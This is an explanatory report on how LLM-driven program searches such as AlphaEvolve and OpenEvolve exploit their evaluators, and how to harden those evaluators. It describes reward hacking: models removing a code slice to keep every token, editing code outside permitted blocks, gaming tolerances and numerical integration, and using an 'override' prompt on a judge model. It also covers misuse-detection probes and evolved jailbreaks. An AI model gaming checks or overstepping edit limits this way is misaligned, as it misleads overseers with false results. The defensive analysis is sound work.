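If the program supplied the loss function, it could halve every value and turn a loss of 6.56 into an apparent 3.28. It could also test itself on easier text. Jin and colleagues prevent this by inserting their own settings when the evaluation runs, replacing any the program has defined. They fix the training text, the validation text, the validation sequence length and the loss function. They also prevent changes to the masks that stop the model from looking at later tokens or other documents. Without these masks, the model could look up the next token instead of predicting it.

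But this also overwrites legitimate improvements. If a program contained a faster way to compute exactly the same loss, the evaluator would replace it with the standard version. Jin and colleagues suggest that future evaluators could check whether two functions are equivalent. That would be hard to do reliably, because two functions can agree on every test and still differ on a rare input.

Their search started from the record as of August 2025, 175.2 seconds. After about 900 programs, OpenAI's o3 model produced one that took 172.68 seconds, about 1.4 per cent less. Its main change was to store some large weight matrices at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. Shorter searches with three other models also beat the record: Claude Sonnet 4 reached 173.28 seconds, GPT-5 174.48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 174.78.

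The change in precision could credibly have produced a real gain, but random variation could account for some of the measured improvement. If repeated timings of the same program had a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, the fastest of 900 equally good programs would appear to save about 2.6 seconds by chance. The winner's loss, 3.280, is also at the limit, so small random differences in training could decide whether it qualifies. Repeated runs of the new program and the old record would show how much of the gain is real.

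Replacing the loss function leaves other ways to cheat, because the loss still depends on the candidate program's predictions. Training code normally receives the correct next tokens along with the input. If the program also had access to them during validation, it could copy them into its predictions, and a correct loss function would return a value close to zero. The evaluator could prevent this by giving the program only the input tokens and computing the loss from its predictions in a separate process. It could also check that the masks hide later tokens by changing some of those tokens and confirming that the earlier predictions stay the same.

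The list of inserted settings doesn't include the timer. A candidate program able to alter the timer or the code that reads it could report a false speed-up without changing the loss.

The formula that guides the search also ignores the number of training steps. It multiplies the average time per step by the final loss, and lower scores rank higher. For example, a program that takes 100 milliseconds per step and reaches a loss of 3.28 scores 328. A program that takes the same time per step but trains for twice as many steps and reaches a loss of 3.10 scores 310, which is better, although it takes twice as long overall. Unless the evaluator fixes the number of steps, the search can favour programs that would do worse in the contest. The final comparison avoids this error by using the total training time of the programs that reach the required loss.

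### A missing slice in the KV-cache study

Poudel and colleagues' search for KV-cache policies, described in the previous section, shows how small an exploit can be. In their strictest test, a policy was supposed to discard 88 per cent of the tokens. Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache. The small gap made the researchers suspicious, so they inspected the tokens and found that both policies had kept all of them.

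A policy gives each token a score and should keep only the *k* highest-scoring tokens. The evolved code used numpy's `argpartition`, which rearranges the token numbers so that the *k* best come last. The slice `[-k:]` then keeps the last *k* numbers. For example, if tokens 0 to 4 score 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and *k* is 2, `argpartition` can return 2, 0, 4, 3, 1, which the slice reduces to 3, 1. Without the slice, the policy returns all five tokens.

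The language model removed the slice, and the evaluator accepted the list without checking its length. A human programmer could easily make the same mistake. The search favoured the faulty program for its high score, so the model need not have intended to cheat.

The exploit also made the scores useless for comparing policies. If a policy keeps every token, its ranking of them has no effect, so good and bad ranking formulas score equally well. After the researchers restored the slice, one policy scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, while FRC, the study's main policy, scored about 84.5. The corrected scores don't show what the search would have found with a working evaluator, since selection could not improve the ranking formula once the exploit had taken over.

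Poudel and colleagues responded with the strict token count described in the previous section, which makes a policy without the slice invalid.

### Why markers do not protect the fixed code

The same exploit appeared in a longer run of 1,500 iterations, which took about three weeks. The researchers had placed the selection function outside the evolve block so that the model would change only the ranking formula. At iteration 1264, a new best program scored 95.61 in Stage 2 of the cascade, about the same as with the full cache. The model had edited the selection function and removed the slice. Elsewhere in the run, it had also cut a data structure outside the block from 22 fields to five.

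The paper's appendices are inconsistent about the evaluator in this run. According to one appendix, the rules already required the number of selected tokens to match the limit, but the program from iteration 1264 could not have passed that check.

The markers around an evolve block are Python comments, so they protect the rest of the file only if the search software enforces them. The version of OpenEvolve in this study did not reject edits outside the block, and its default prompt did not tell the model that the markers restricted where it could edit.

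Adding that instruction to the prompt would probably help, but nothing would enforce it. Poudel and colleagues recommend stating the rule in the prompt and enforcing it in the software that applies the edits. They expect stronger reasoning models to follow unenforced rules more often. But even if only one edit in 1,000 broke the rule, a run with 1,500 independent edits would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one violation.

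This result weakens the case for relying on scoped edits. Cheng and colleagues argue that scoped edits would have protected the Prism memory limit, because the variable could have been outside the evolve block. But the KV-cache run used scoped edits in OpenEvolve, and the model still changed code outside the block. Limiting the size of edits would not have helped either, because the exploit required deleting just five characters.

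A more reliable method is to extract only the evolve block from each new program and insert it into a clean copy of the fixed code, which discards any changes elsewhere. The software should also reject edits that add or move the block's markers, since such edits could enlarge the editable region.

Code inside the evolve block can interfere with code outside it. In Python, for instance, a later function definition replaces an earlier one with the same name. If the block comes after the selection function, the model can redefine that function there without editing the original, so the evaluator still has to check the output.

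The researchers chose to report the program from iteration 1073 of the long run, which had left the selection function intact and scored 90.70 in Stage 2. That score was within about half a point of FRC's under the same limit, and the program used the same three signals to rank tokens. They rejected the program from iteration 1264 because its score came from a broken rule.

The researchers were right to reject a program that did not perform the task, but the search itself had abandoned the program they reported. Two other runs with the same settings stalled before saving any results, so the researchers treat the finding as suggestive and don't claim the search would reliably reach such a policy again. A rule set in advance, such as reporting the highest-scoring program that passes every validity check, would leave less room for judgement after the run.

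### What the evaluator must check and control

Most of these exploits would fail if trusted code checked every required property of the finished output and measured or supplied every quantity that enters the score. The table applies this design to the tasks above.

| Task | What to check in the output | What the evaluator should control |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Correct answers on new inputs, with no old answers left in memory | Inputs, reference answers, timer |
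| Expert placement | Every token reaches an expert | Workload, token counts, timer |
| Prism | The models on each GPU fit in its memory | Memory limits, model sizes, prices |
| Cloudcast | Every destination receives all the data | Data sizes, prices |
| NanoGPT | Predictions do not depend on later tokens | Text, loss function, timer |
| KV cache | The policy keeps exactly the permitted number of different tokens | Token limit, test questions, scoring |

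The safest arrangement is to run the candidate program in a separate process that receives inputs and returns only data, such as a list of tokens or an assignment of models to GPUs. The program can then catch exceptions or redefine functions in its own process without affecting the checks.

This is harder when the score depends on speed, because an external timer also counts the time needed to pass data between processes. If that adds 0.1 milliseconds, the overhead would be nearly eight times the 0.013 milliseconds that the original ReLU task took, but only about 1.4 per cent of the 6.97 milliseconds that the longer version takes.

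An evaluator can check only the requirements its author has thought of. Cheng and colleagues began requiring a copy of every expert only after a program had left most experts out. The Stanford developers warn that after they fix known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. They recommend inspecting any high-scoring output, even if it has passed every automatic check.

Cheng and colleagues also recommend adversarial tests. Before the search begins, the user can write a few programs that deliberately cheat and confirm that the evaluator rejects them. A kernel that returns untouched memory, a balancer that leaves out most of the experts and a cache policy that keeps every token would each take only a few lines.

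## Numerical and boundary exploits in mathematical problems

Mathematical problems have exact statements, so it is usually clear what a program should do. But the evaluator can test those statements only with a limited number of digits and sample points, and a program can exploit the difference. Georgiev and colleagues give the fullest account of such exploits in their study of 67 problems, published on 3 November 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest.

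The study gives examples of exploits but doesn't report how often they occurred. Terence Tao, a mathematician and coauthor of the study, writes in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve is "extremely good" at finding exploits and that designing an evaluator without them takes "a non-trivial amount of human effort".

### A misleading integral

In the first problem the team tried, the aim was to find a function *f* that makes this ratio as large as possible:

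min ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x* / (∫ |*f*(*x*)| d*x*)², with the minimum taken over shifts *t* from 0 to 1.

Mathematicians had proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score.

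A score above 0.411 must be wrong because it contradicts a theorem, but a milder version of the same exploit that scored 0.39 would have looked like a discovery.

The paper doesn't print the irregular functions, but a simple invented one shows how an integral can go wrong. Suppose the evaluator estimates the integral of

*f*(*x*) = 0.001 + sin²(π*Nx*)

from 0 to 1 by averaging its values at multiples of 1/*N*. The sine is zero at all of these points, so every sample is 0.001 and so is the estimate. Between the samples the function rises to 1.001, and the true integral is 0.501. If a score divides by the square of this integral and the rest of the formula is correct, the score comes out about 250,000 times too high.

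Doubling the number of samples would catch this function, because half the samples would fall on its peaks, but a function that oscillates twice as fast would pass the finer grid. Shifting the grid by a random amount is also not enough, because the estimate is still below 0.011 for about 6 per cent of shifts, and a search that tests thousands of programs will keep those that happen to get such a shift.

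Georgiev and colleagues write that they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width if they tried the problem again. That setup improved the known bounds in several related problems. In one, a function with 50,000 steps raised a lower bound to 0.961, compared with 0.9016 in other researchers' work.

A step function is constant on each step, so one sample per step captures it completely. If the steps have width *w* and heights *a*ᵢ, the integral is exactly *w* Σ*a*ᵢ. Several of the related problems also need the peak of the autoconvolution, which must be at a grid point, as with AlphaEvolve's 600-step function. Convolving one step with another gives a triangular bump that starts, peaks and ends at multiples of *w*, so the sum of the bumps is linear between neighbouring multiples and is highest at one of them.

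For two steps of width 1 with heights 1 and 3, the autoconvolution at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 0, 1, 6, 9 and 0, so its peak is exactly 9. The ratio above uses a minimum instead of a peak. The same argument works if the range of shifts ends on the grid, because a straight line is also lowest at one of its ends.

None of this helps if the formula is wrong. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an open system based on OpenEvolve and tests it on some of AlphaEvolve's problems. The paper reports that AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for one of the autocorrelation problems contains several typos and therefore scores a different problem. Wang, Su and colleagues corrected the typos, so their bounds for that problem can't be compared directly with AlphaEvolve's.

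### What happens between the sample points

Many problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator that tests only sample points can miss a dip between them. For example,

(*x* − 0.50)(*x* − 0.51)

is never negative at a multiple of 0.01. At 0.505, however, it equals −0.000025.

A limit on the slope of *f* can rule out negative values between samples. Suppose the slope is never steeper than *L*, up or down, and the samples are a distance *h* apart. Every point is within *h*/2 of a sample, so the value of *f* at that point is at most *Lh*/2 lower than at the sample. If *f* is at least *Lh*/2 at every sample, it cannot be negative anywhere.

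On the interval from 0 to 1, the slope of the example is at most 1.01. With samples 0.01 apart, the margin is 1.01 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.00505. The function is zero at the samples 0.50 and 0.51, which is below the margin, so it fails. The test also rejects some valid functions, such as (*x* − 0.505)² + 0.001, whose lowest samples are only just above 0.001. With ten times as many samples, the margin falls to 0.000505 and this function passes. The limit *L* has to come from a proof, for example from a polynomial's coefficients. Estimating *L* from the samples would bring back the original problem, because a program could put the steep parts between samples.

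Using a slope limit to bound sampling error can require many samples. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for polynomials with coefficients of 1 or −1 whose absolute value varies as little as possible around the unit circle. The evaluator measured the highest and lowest values on a grid of points, and the researchers checked the finished polynomials on finer grids. Sampling error can only make a polynomial look flatter than it is, because the true maximum is at least as high as the sampled one and the true minimum at least as low. Bernstein's inequality limits the slope of a polynomial of degree *n* on the circle to *n* times its maximum. Using this limit to guarantee the maximum of a polynomial of degree 100 to within 1 per cent takes about 32,000 samples, which is practical for a few of the best candidates but may be too slow for every candidate.

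The researchers used a slope limit to repair an exploit in a problem about graphs. The question is how few triangles a large graph can have if it contains a given share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 examples, and the edge density and triangle density of each were plotted as a point. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath.

The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. Two simple graphs show this:

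- Divide the vertices into two equal groups and join every pair from different groups. The graph has half of all possible edges and no triangles.
- Do the same with three groups. The graph has two thirds of all possible edges and two ninths of all possible triangles.

According to the straight line between these points, a graph with 60 per cent of the edges would need only 13.3 per cent of the triangles, but the proven minimum is 14.2 per cent. AlphaEvolve chose its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, so the calculated area fell below the smallest possible value.

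The repair relies on the fact that the minimum triangle density never falls as the edge density rises, and rises at most three times as fast. From each point, the new evaluator draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measures the area under all these lines. The true curve never lies above them, so no choice of points can score better than the true curve. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

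The researchers could recognise the exploit because they knew the right answer. In an open problem, an unexpected result may instead mean that their expectation was wrong. When they used AlphaEvolve to map which pairs of constants satisfy an inequality about polynomials, it ruled out fewer pairs than they had predicted. They inspected its polynomials and found that they had overlooked a consequence of the problem's condition that the roots sum to zero.

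### Nearly coincident points and nearly parallel lines

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To disprove this, AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high precision. According to Tao, AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the points in almost the same location, so their distances differed by too little for the evaluator to detect.

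A smaller tolerance would only have moved the points closer together. The final evaluator instead scaled each polygon to the same diameter, measured how unequal the four distances were, and divided by the square of the shortest side. If points about *s* apart lie side by side as seen from a vertex at distance 1, their distances from that vertex differ by about *s*²/2. Dividing by *s* leaves *s*/2, which a program could still reduce by moving the points together, but dividing by *s*² leaves 1/2 however close they are. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, a kind mathematicians already knew, but none in which every vertex is equidistant from four.

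Nearly parallel lines cause similar trouble in a problem about infinite cylinders that all touch one another. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch if their axes are exactly 2 apart, so the researchers minimised the sum of the squared differences between the axis distances and 2. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by the sine of the angle between them. When the lines are nearly parallel, it divides one tiny number by another, and rounding errors can dominate the result. The researchers therefore required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100.

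For seven cylinders, which other mathematicians had already proved possible, AlphaEvolve reduced the sum to about 10⁻²³. A single distance could still be wrong by about 3 × 10⁻¹², so the result is only a starting point for a proof. For eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve never got the sum below 0.003, which suggests but doesn't prove that eight is impossible.

Programs can also exploit penalties for overlap. In one set of packing problems, AlphaEvolve had to fit copies of a shape into the smallest possible larger copy. It minimised the size of the larger copy plus the total area of overlap. Georgiev and colleagues write that they chose the penalty so that no locally optimal packing could contain overlaps, but area is a weak measure of overlap at corners. If the corner of a square pokes a distance δ straight into a flat edge, the overlap has an area of δ². If an overlap 0.001 deep let the outer shape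 shrink by 0.001, the penalty would be only 0.000001. Giving the area more weight shrinks the overlap that improves the score but doesn't eliminate it. A penalty based on the depth of the overlap would eliminate it if the weight were high enough.

### Fractions and intervals

When rounding could change the result, the evaluator can calculate with fractions. Georgiev and colleagues built both a floating-point and a rational evaluator for a problem about the uncertainty principle, which limits how closely a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined. The score depends on where a test function last changes from negative to positive, and a smaller value is better.

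The researchers had AlphaEvolve choose the function's double roots, where it touches zero without crossing it. These roots are sensitive to rounding. In the best function it found, the last sign change gives a bound of 0.3216, and the furthest double root is at 141.4 in the polynomial's variable. If the function dipped even slightly below zero there, the last sign change would move out to that point and the bound would be about 22.5, too large to be useful. An evaluator that missed the dip would still report 0.3216.

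The rational evaluator was slower but more reliable than the floating-point one, which the researchers describe as leaky. Fractions never need rounding, but their numerators and denominators grow quickly. The best function has 12 double roots, so its polynomial has degree at least 24, and raising a number with seven decimal places to the 24th power gives a denominator of 10¹⁶⁸. A search could limit the extra computation by using fractions only for candidates that are about to become the new best. This would also stop a false record from becoming the starting point for later programs.

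AlphaEvolve's bound improved from 0.3283 with six double roots to 0.3216 with twelve, but other mathematicians had already announced 0.3102. For related bounds on the density of sphere packings, the researchers needed both rational arithmetic and extended precision, which keeps more digits than the standard format and so reduces rounding errors without eliminating them.

Another option is to search only among objects that a computer can represent exactly. Deciding whether a point lies on a line, for instance, requires an exact comparison, so when the researchers looked for arrangements in which many points lie on many lines, they used only points with integer coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This restriction excludes arrangements that can't be drawn on an integer grid.

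Tao also recommends interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is guaranteed to contain it. The sum of [*a*, *b*] and [*c*, *d*] is [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*. The computer rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, so the true value stays inside the range.

This makes it possible to test a whole stretch of a function at once. For *x* anywhere in [0.52, 0.53], the earlier example (*x* − 0.50)(*x* − 0.51) gives

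[0.02, 0.03] × [0.01, 0.02] = [0.0002, 0.0006],

so the function is positive throughout that range. For *x* in [0.50, 0.51], the result is [0, 0.01] × [−0.01, 0] = [−0.0001, 0], and the evaluator refuses to certify it. The true minimum is only −0.000025, because the calculation treats the two factors as if they could vary independently. When a range is too wide to settle the question, the evaluator can divide it into smaller pieces and try again.

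An interval test can reject fewer valid functions than a test that uses a single slope limit. The valid function (*x* − 0.505)² + 0.001 failed the slope test with a spacing of 0.01, but it passes the interval test with pieces of the same width. In the most difficult piece, from 0.50 to 0.51, the computed bounds on the square are −0.000025 and 0.000025 even if the computer treats it as an ordinary product, so the sum is positive.

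Intervals alone can't prove an exact equality, because a range that contains zero usually contains other numbers too. But they can sometimes prove that an exact solution lies near an approximate one. For example, *x*² − 2 is negative at 1.41 and positive at 1.42, so it must be zero somewhere in between. Similar theorems cover systems with many unknowns.

Some of the study's results, including its candidate spherical designs, still need a proof of this kind. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a certain degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. A true design has an error of exactly zero, but the evaluator accepted any set with a total error below 10⁻⁸. AlphaEvolve found new sets of 198 to 204 points for degree 19 and of 234 and 236 points for degree 21. Georgiev and colleagues count these as improvements on the published bounds, but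 describe them as high-precision candidates and leave their certification to future work. The evidence for them is therefore weaker than for the 593 spheres, which have an exact certificate.

### Scores that err on the safe side

Sometimes the evaluator can't compute the true value but can compute a bound that is guaranteed to be no better than the true value. If the evaluator always uses this bound as the score, a program can't gain from the uncertainty.

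In one test, AlphaEvolve looked for functions that come close to the limit set by the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which compares the size of a function with that of its Fourier transform. Each program could choose how finely to divide its function into steps and where to cut it off, and the evaluator scored the resulting step function itself. Every step function is a legitimate candidate, so if the evaluator computes the ratio of the two sizes accurately, that ratio is a valid lower bound on the limit, however coarse the steps are. AlphaEvolve found the known best function, a Gaussian, almost immediately. Tao reports that letting programs choose their own settings worked well, provided the score allowed conservatively for the approximation error.

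The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. A program describes the movement as a list of positions. A naive evaluator would check only that the shape fits at each listed position, so the sofa could pass through the corner of the wall while moving from one position to the next. The actual evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement.

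The slope argument gives one way to do this. If a point on the sofa travels at most a distance *s* between two listed positions, it is always within *s*/2 of one of them. A point at least *s*/2 from the walls in both positions therefore stays inside. Listing more positions reduces *s* and preserves more of the sofa, so the scoring rewards programs that describe the movement accurately. With conservative scoring, AlphaEvolve rediscovered Joseph Gerver's optimal sofa and found new designs for variants, including a three-dimensional one.

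An independent calculation can catch errors that a safety margin doesn't cover. In the Kakeya needle problem, programs overlap thin triangles or parallelograms to minimize the total area they cover. The evaluator computed this area with a geometry library. The researchers also estimated it by testing whether points on a dense grid or at random positions fell inside the shapes. The two methods share little code, so a program would be unlikely to produce the same wrong area in both.

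Such a check finds large errors but can miss small ones. For a true area of 0.2 in a unit square, a million random points give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.0004. That is precise enough to expose a program that made the library drop a whole triangle, but not to confirm a record that depends on the fifth decimal place.

### Cheap language models as part of a test

Georgiev and colleagues also list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited. The evolved programs could call such models in some experiments, including on a set of logic puzzles in the style of Raymond Smullyan, where characters may lie.

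Commenters on Tao's post picked out one prompt from the paper. It told the model that "a critical system override is now in effect" and that it must answer only with the truth, as an angel would, then asked whether the prize was behind door B. The prompt earned $110, a perfect score.

The prompt doesn't solve the puzzle, because it replaces a character who might lie with one who can't. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer would not help, because the prompt changes the model's behaviour every time. Majority voting reduces random, independent mistakes. If a model makes these 10 per cent of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The evaluator could instead let ordinary code play the characters and accept questions only in a formal language, so that no question could change a fixed rule for when a character lies.

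### From tested examples to a proof

An evaluator can check a construction for one size exactly and still leave open whether it works for every size. This matters in the finite-field version of the Kakeya problem. Here the coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime *p*, so *d*-dimensional space has only *p*ᵈ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues wanted constructions for infinitely many primes, but an evaluator can test only a few. They combined AlphaEvolve with two other Google systems:

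1. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that builds a set for any suitable prime. Its score was the average size, suitably scaled, over many large primes.
2. Deep Think, a reasoning system, looked for a formula for the size and a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
3. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes.
4. In one instance, AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

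The whole process worked in three dimensions. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one construction gives a set of at most

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points. That is 53 of the 125 points for *p* = 5, and 697 of 2,197 for *p* = 13. A mistake in an exact formula like this is likely to show up as soon as someone counts the points.

In four dimensions, the process failed at two steps. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, which could succeed only if Lean's mathematical library already contained everything the proof needed. The formula also had an error term of at most an unknown constant times *p*^1.5, which is about 47 for *p* = 13, so the formula could be consistent with almost any count. The researchers had to check the proof by hand, and they did the same in five dimensions.

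The Lean community's chat archive links to the published formal proof, so others can check it in Lean. A successful check establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. The check also doesn't show that the result is new. Tao recalls that the team once believed it had a noticeable improvement in four dimensions, then found essentially the same construction in a paper by Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao.

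Another experiment shows why tests at a few sizes, even large ones, can mislead. AlphaEvolve looked for sets of *N* numbers modulo *p* that have few distinct sums and few distinct products. For primes around a billion, it found sets with slightly fewer than *N*^1.5 of each, where *N*^1.5 is the order of magnitude of the best general construction. The counts were correct, but the researchers concluded that the advantage arose because the sets were small and would become negligible as *N* grew. The relevant term depends on log log *N*, which is about 2.3 for these sets and only 5.4 for *N* = 10¹⁰⁰, so no practical test could have shown the trend.

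Google Research's *AI as a research partner* similarly requires AI-assisted discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science to have a proof that either a computer can confirm without human help or an expert certifies. The Kakeya results met this standard through Lean in three dimensions and human checking in four and five.

### How much a tolerance adds to a circle packing

When a program can gain by approaching the limit of what is allowed, a search will find that limit. In a test about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, AlphaEvolve's program referred to the evaluator's tolerance by name in its code and moved every block back by exactly twice that amount. This was harmless because the evaluator counted a stack as stable only if its centre of gravity was inside the table's edge by more than the tolerance. The shift kept the stack safely within that limit and reduced the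 overhang by a tiny amount.

Evaluators for circle packing often accept small violations of the constraints. For the benchmark with 26 circles in a unit square, Wang and colleagues report that OpenEvolve's evaluator lets circles overlap or stick out of the square by up to 0.000001. Two touching circles can each grow in radius by half that amount and still pass. If all 26 do so, the sum of the radii increases by 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013.

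A program can gain slightly more by moving the centres as well. With a tolerance of ε, the evaluator accepts exactly the packings made by packing circles strictly into a square of side 1 + ε and then adding ε/2 to every radius. Enlarging the square adds about 2.636ε to the best possible sum and enlarging the radii adds 13ε, for a total of about 15.6ε, or 0.0000156 for OpenEvolve's tolerance.

The table compares this with the reported scores. The OpenEvolve figure is the best legitimate score that Ishibashi and colleagues obtained when they used the problem to test ways of detecting exploits.

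| System | Sum of radii | Tolerance | Most that the tolerance can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | None | 0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598283 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000016 |
| ThetaEvolve, after correction | 2.63598308 | None | 0 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.63599 | 0.000001 by default | 0.0000156 |

ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is 0.00012, about 77 times what its tolerance could add, so the improvement is real. ThetaEvolve's search used OpenEvolve's tolerance, but Wang and colleagues then shrank the circles slightly to make the packing strictly valid. They also note that reducing every radius by the full 0.000001, which is certain to remove every violation, would still leave their packings ahead of AlphaEvolve's. That correction would lower the score by 0.000026, less than a quarter of the lead.

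The order of the other systems is much less certain. ThetaEvolve leads ShinkaEvolve by 0.00000025, which is less than the tolerance could add to ShinkaEvolve's score. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues give ShinkaEvolve's score as 2.635983283, which would put it narrowly ahead. They note that ShinkaEvolve's developers also scored their packing with no tolerance, and only such strict scores can settle the order. OpenEvolve's score looks the best, but if those runs used the default tolerance, a packing no better than ThetaEvolve's could have reached 2.63599.

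Georgiev and colleagues attach little importance to gains in the later decimal places, which they regard as largely a matter of computing time. They had published a simplified packing with truncated values, which was enough to improve the third decimal place. Computing time may explain small refinements, but Wang and colleagues found that their own packing is asymmetric while AlphaEvolve's is symmetric, so the later searches did more than refine the same arrangement.

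Rounded records also cause confusion. OpenEvolve's prompt for this problem, reproduced in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), gives AlphaEvolve's result as 2.635. A packing that scored 2.6355 would beat the number in the prompt but not AlphaEvolve's packing. A high score may not come from the search, either. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that can search the web, and in one query the system looks for the coordinates of a published packing with a sum of about 2.635977 so that the next program can use it directly.

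A strict evaluator could require a gap of at least 10⁻⁹ between every pair of circles and between every circle and the sides of the square. This gap is far larger than the rounding error in these calculations. By the same calculation as before, with the sign reversed, it would lower the best possible score by less than 0.00000003.

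## High scores that fail on new data

A strict checker can determine whether a circle packing is valid, and the sum of the radii is exactly what the user wants to know. Engineering tasks rarely have a score like that. The evaluator runs a program on some test cases or in a simulator, and the user hopes for similar results elsewhere. Even if the scoring code is correct, the winning program can perform worse on new cases.

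### Noise, fitted cases and proxies

Take an invented program that plans delivery routes. During the search it scores 90 on 20 test days in a simulator with random traffic. When someone scores it many more times on the same 20 days, it averages 87. On a thousand new days in the same simulator it averages 82, and on real roads 75. The error of 15 points has three parts:

- Noise accounts for 3 points, because the traffic happened to be light the first time.
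- Fitting to the test cases accounts for 5, because the program suits those 20 days better than others.
- The other 7 arise because the simulator is a proxy, a stand-in for the real goal, and the program does better there than on real roads.

Scoring the program more often removes only the first 3 points. Adding test days also reduces the 5 points, but even a million simulated days would not reduce the 7. A child program's luck with the traffic is independent of its parent's, but the child inherits any code that suits the 20 days or the simulator.

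Cheng and colleagues point out that how realistic a simulator must be depends on both the system and the solutions the search can try. A simulator that doesn't model traffic jams might be good enough for comparing routes that people draw up, but useless once the search produces programs that send every van down the same road.

### Evolving probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind ran into these problems when it used AlphaEvolve to help detect misuse of its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a prompt has some property, using the numbers a language model computes internally while processing the prompt. These probes were meant to detect prompts asking for help with a cyberattack.

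Training probes on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones, so the researchers wanted a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. They started AlphaEvolve from an existing design, the attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a prompt. In one large run, AlphaEvolve tested about 2,500 designs.

The score AlphaEvolve tried to minimise was the largest of several weighted error rates. According to the appendix, the weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 40 for false alarms on long prompts, 6.7 for false alarms on cybersecurity prompts, and 4 for missed attacks, whether short or long. For example, a probe that flags 0.3 per cent of ordinary prompts and misses 10 per cent of attacks, with no other errors, has weighted error rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so its score is 0.6. Catching more attacks would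 not improve that score until its false alarms fell. The paper's final metric is a weighted average, which the researchers had not yet settled on when they ran AlphaEvolve.

The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts, and the test prompts also differed in kind. For instance, the ordinary prompts in the test set were all about coding, while none in the validation set were. In the AlphaEvolve run, each probe was trained on 70 per cent of the short attacks and ordinary prompts in the training data, and the rest were used to set its alarm threshold. Each probe was then scored on the validation data plus some long prompts that the rest of the paper uses only for testing, so the long-prompt results are not fully held out. It is unclear how much this affects them, because according to the main text the score excluded false alarms on long prompts, but the appendix gives those false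 alarms a weight of 40.

Kramár and colleagues think the contamination was minor, since the evolved designs also did well on other data with a different language model. This is weak evidence because the evolved probes only tied with the attention probe on those datasets. The training and test data were also alike, so the comparison did not test whether probes trained on short prompts work on long ones.

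### What the probes gained on test data

The run closed about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect one. The gain was smaller in the paper's main results, for which the researchers retrained the probes and used the final metric. The table gives percentages from that comparison.

| Error on test data | Attention probe | Evolved, early in run | Evolved, end of run |
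|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.88 | 7.79 | 4.76 |
| False alarms on long prompts | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.72 |
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 9.98 | 9.28 | 9.74 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.40 | 42.28 | 11.28 |
| Overall weighted error | 3.53 | 2.87 | 2.53 |

The overall error fell by 28 per cent, which isn't directly comparable with the half because the two measures weight errors differently. But Kramár and colleagues also write that the evolved probes improved less on the test metrics than the progress of the run suggested. They attribute much of the early progress to noise. A probe's training starts from random numbers, and some starts happen to suit the score. To reduce this noise, they had the evaluator train each design from several starts.

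The remaining gain is probably real. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the run that did best on validation data. When they simulated repeating this procedure, the evolved design beat the attention probe more than 96 per cent of the time and the researchers' own best design about half the time.

The improvement came mostly from attacks in long prompts, where the attention probe had been almost useless. Jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, did not count toward the score. The evolved probes missed more of them, which the overall error did not show. A stricter threshold may explain some of the additional misses, since the evolved probes also raised fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts.

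To test their defences, the researchers also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for a model that writes jailbreaks. In early runs, some jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted a missing reply as a successful attack. The researchers report that surprising failures of this kind were common. They changed the metric to count a missing reply as a failed attack, and evolution eventually raised the success rate from 20 to 26 per cent.

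Late in the probe run, the best programs began to include odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues suspect these came from one of their prompts, which asked for an unusual idea and added "Make it crazy with a capital C". The final program was also more complicated than the early one but had a lower test error, so strange code late in a run does not by itself indicate overfitting.

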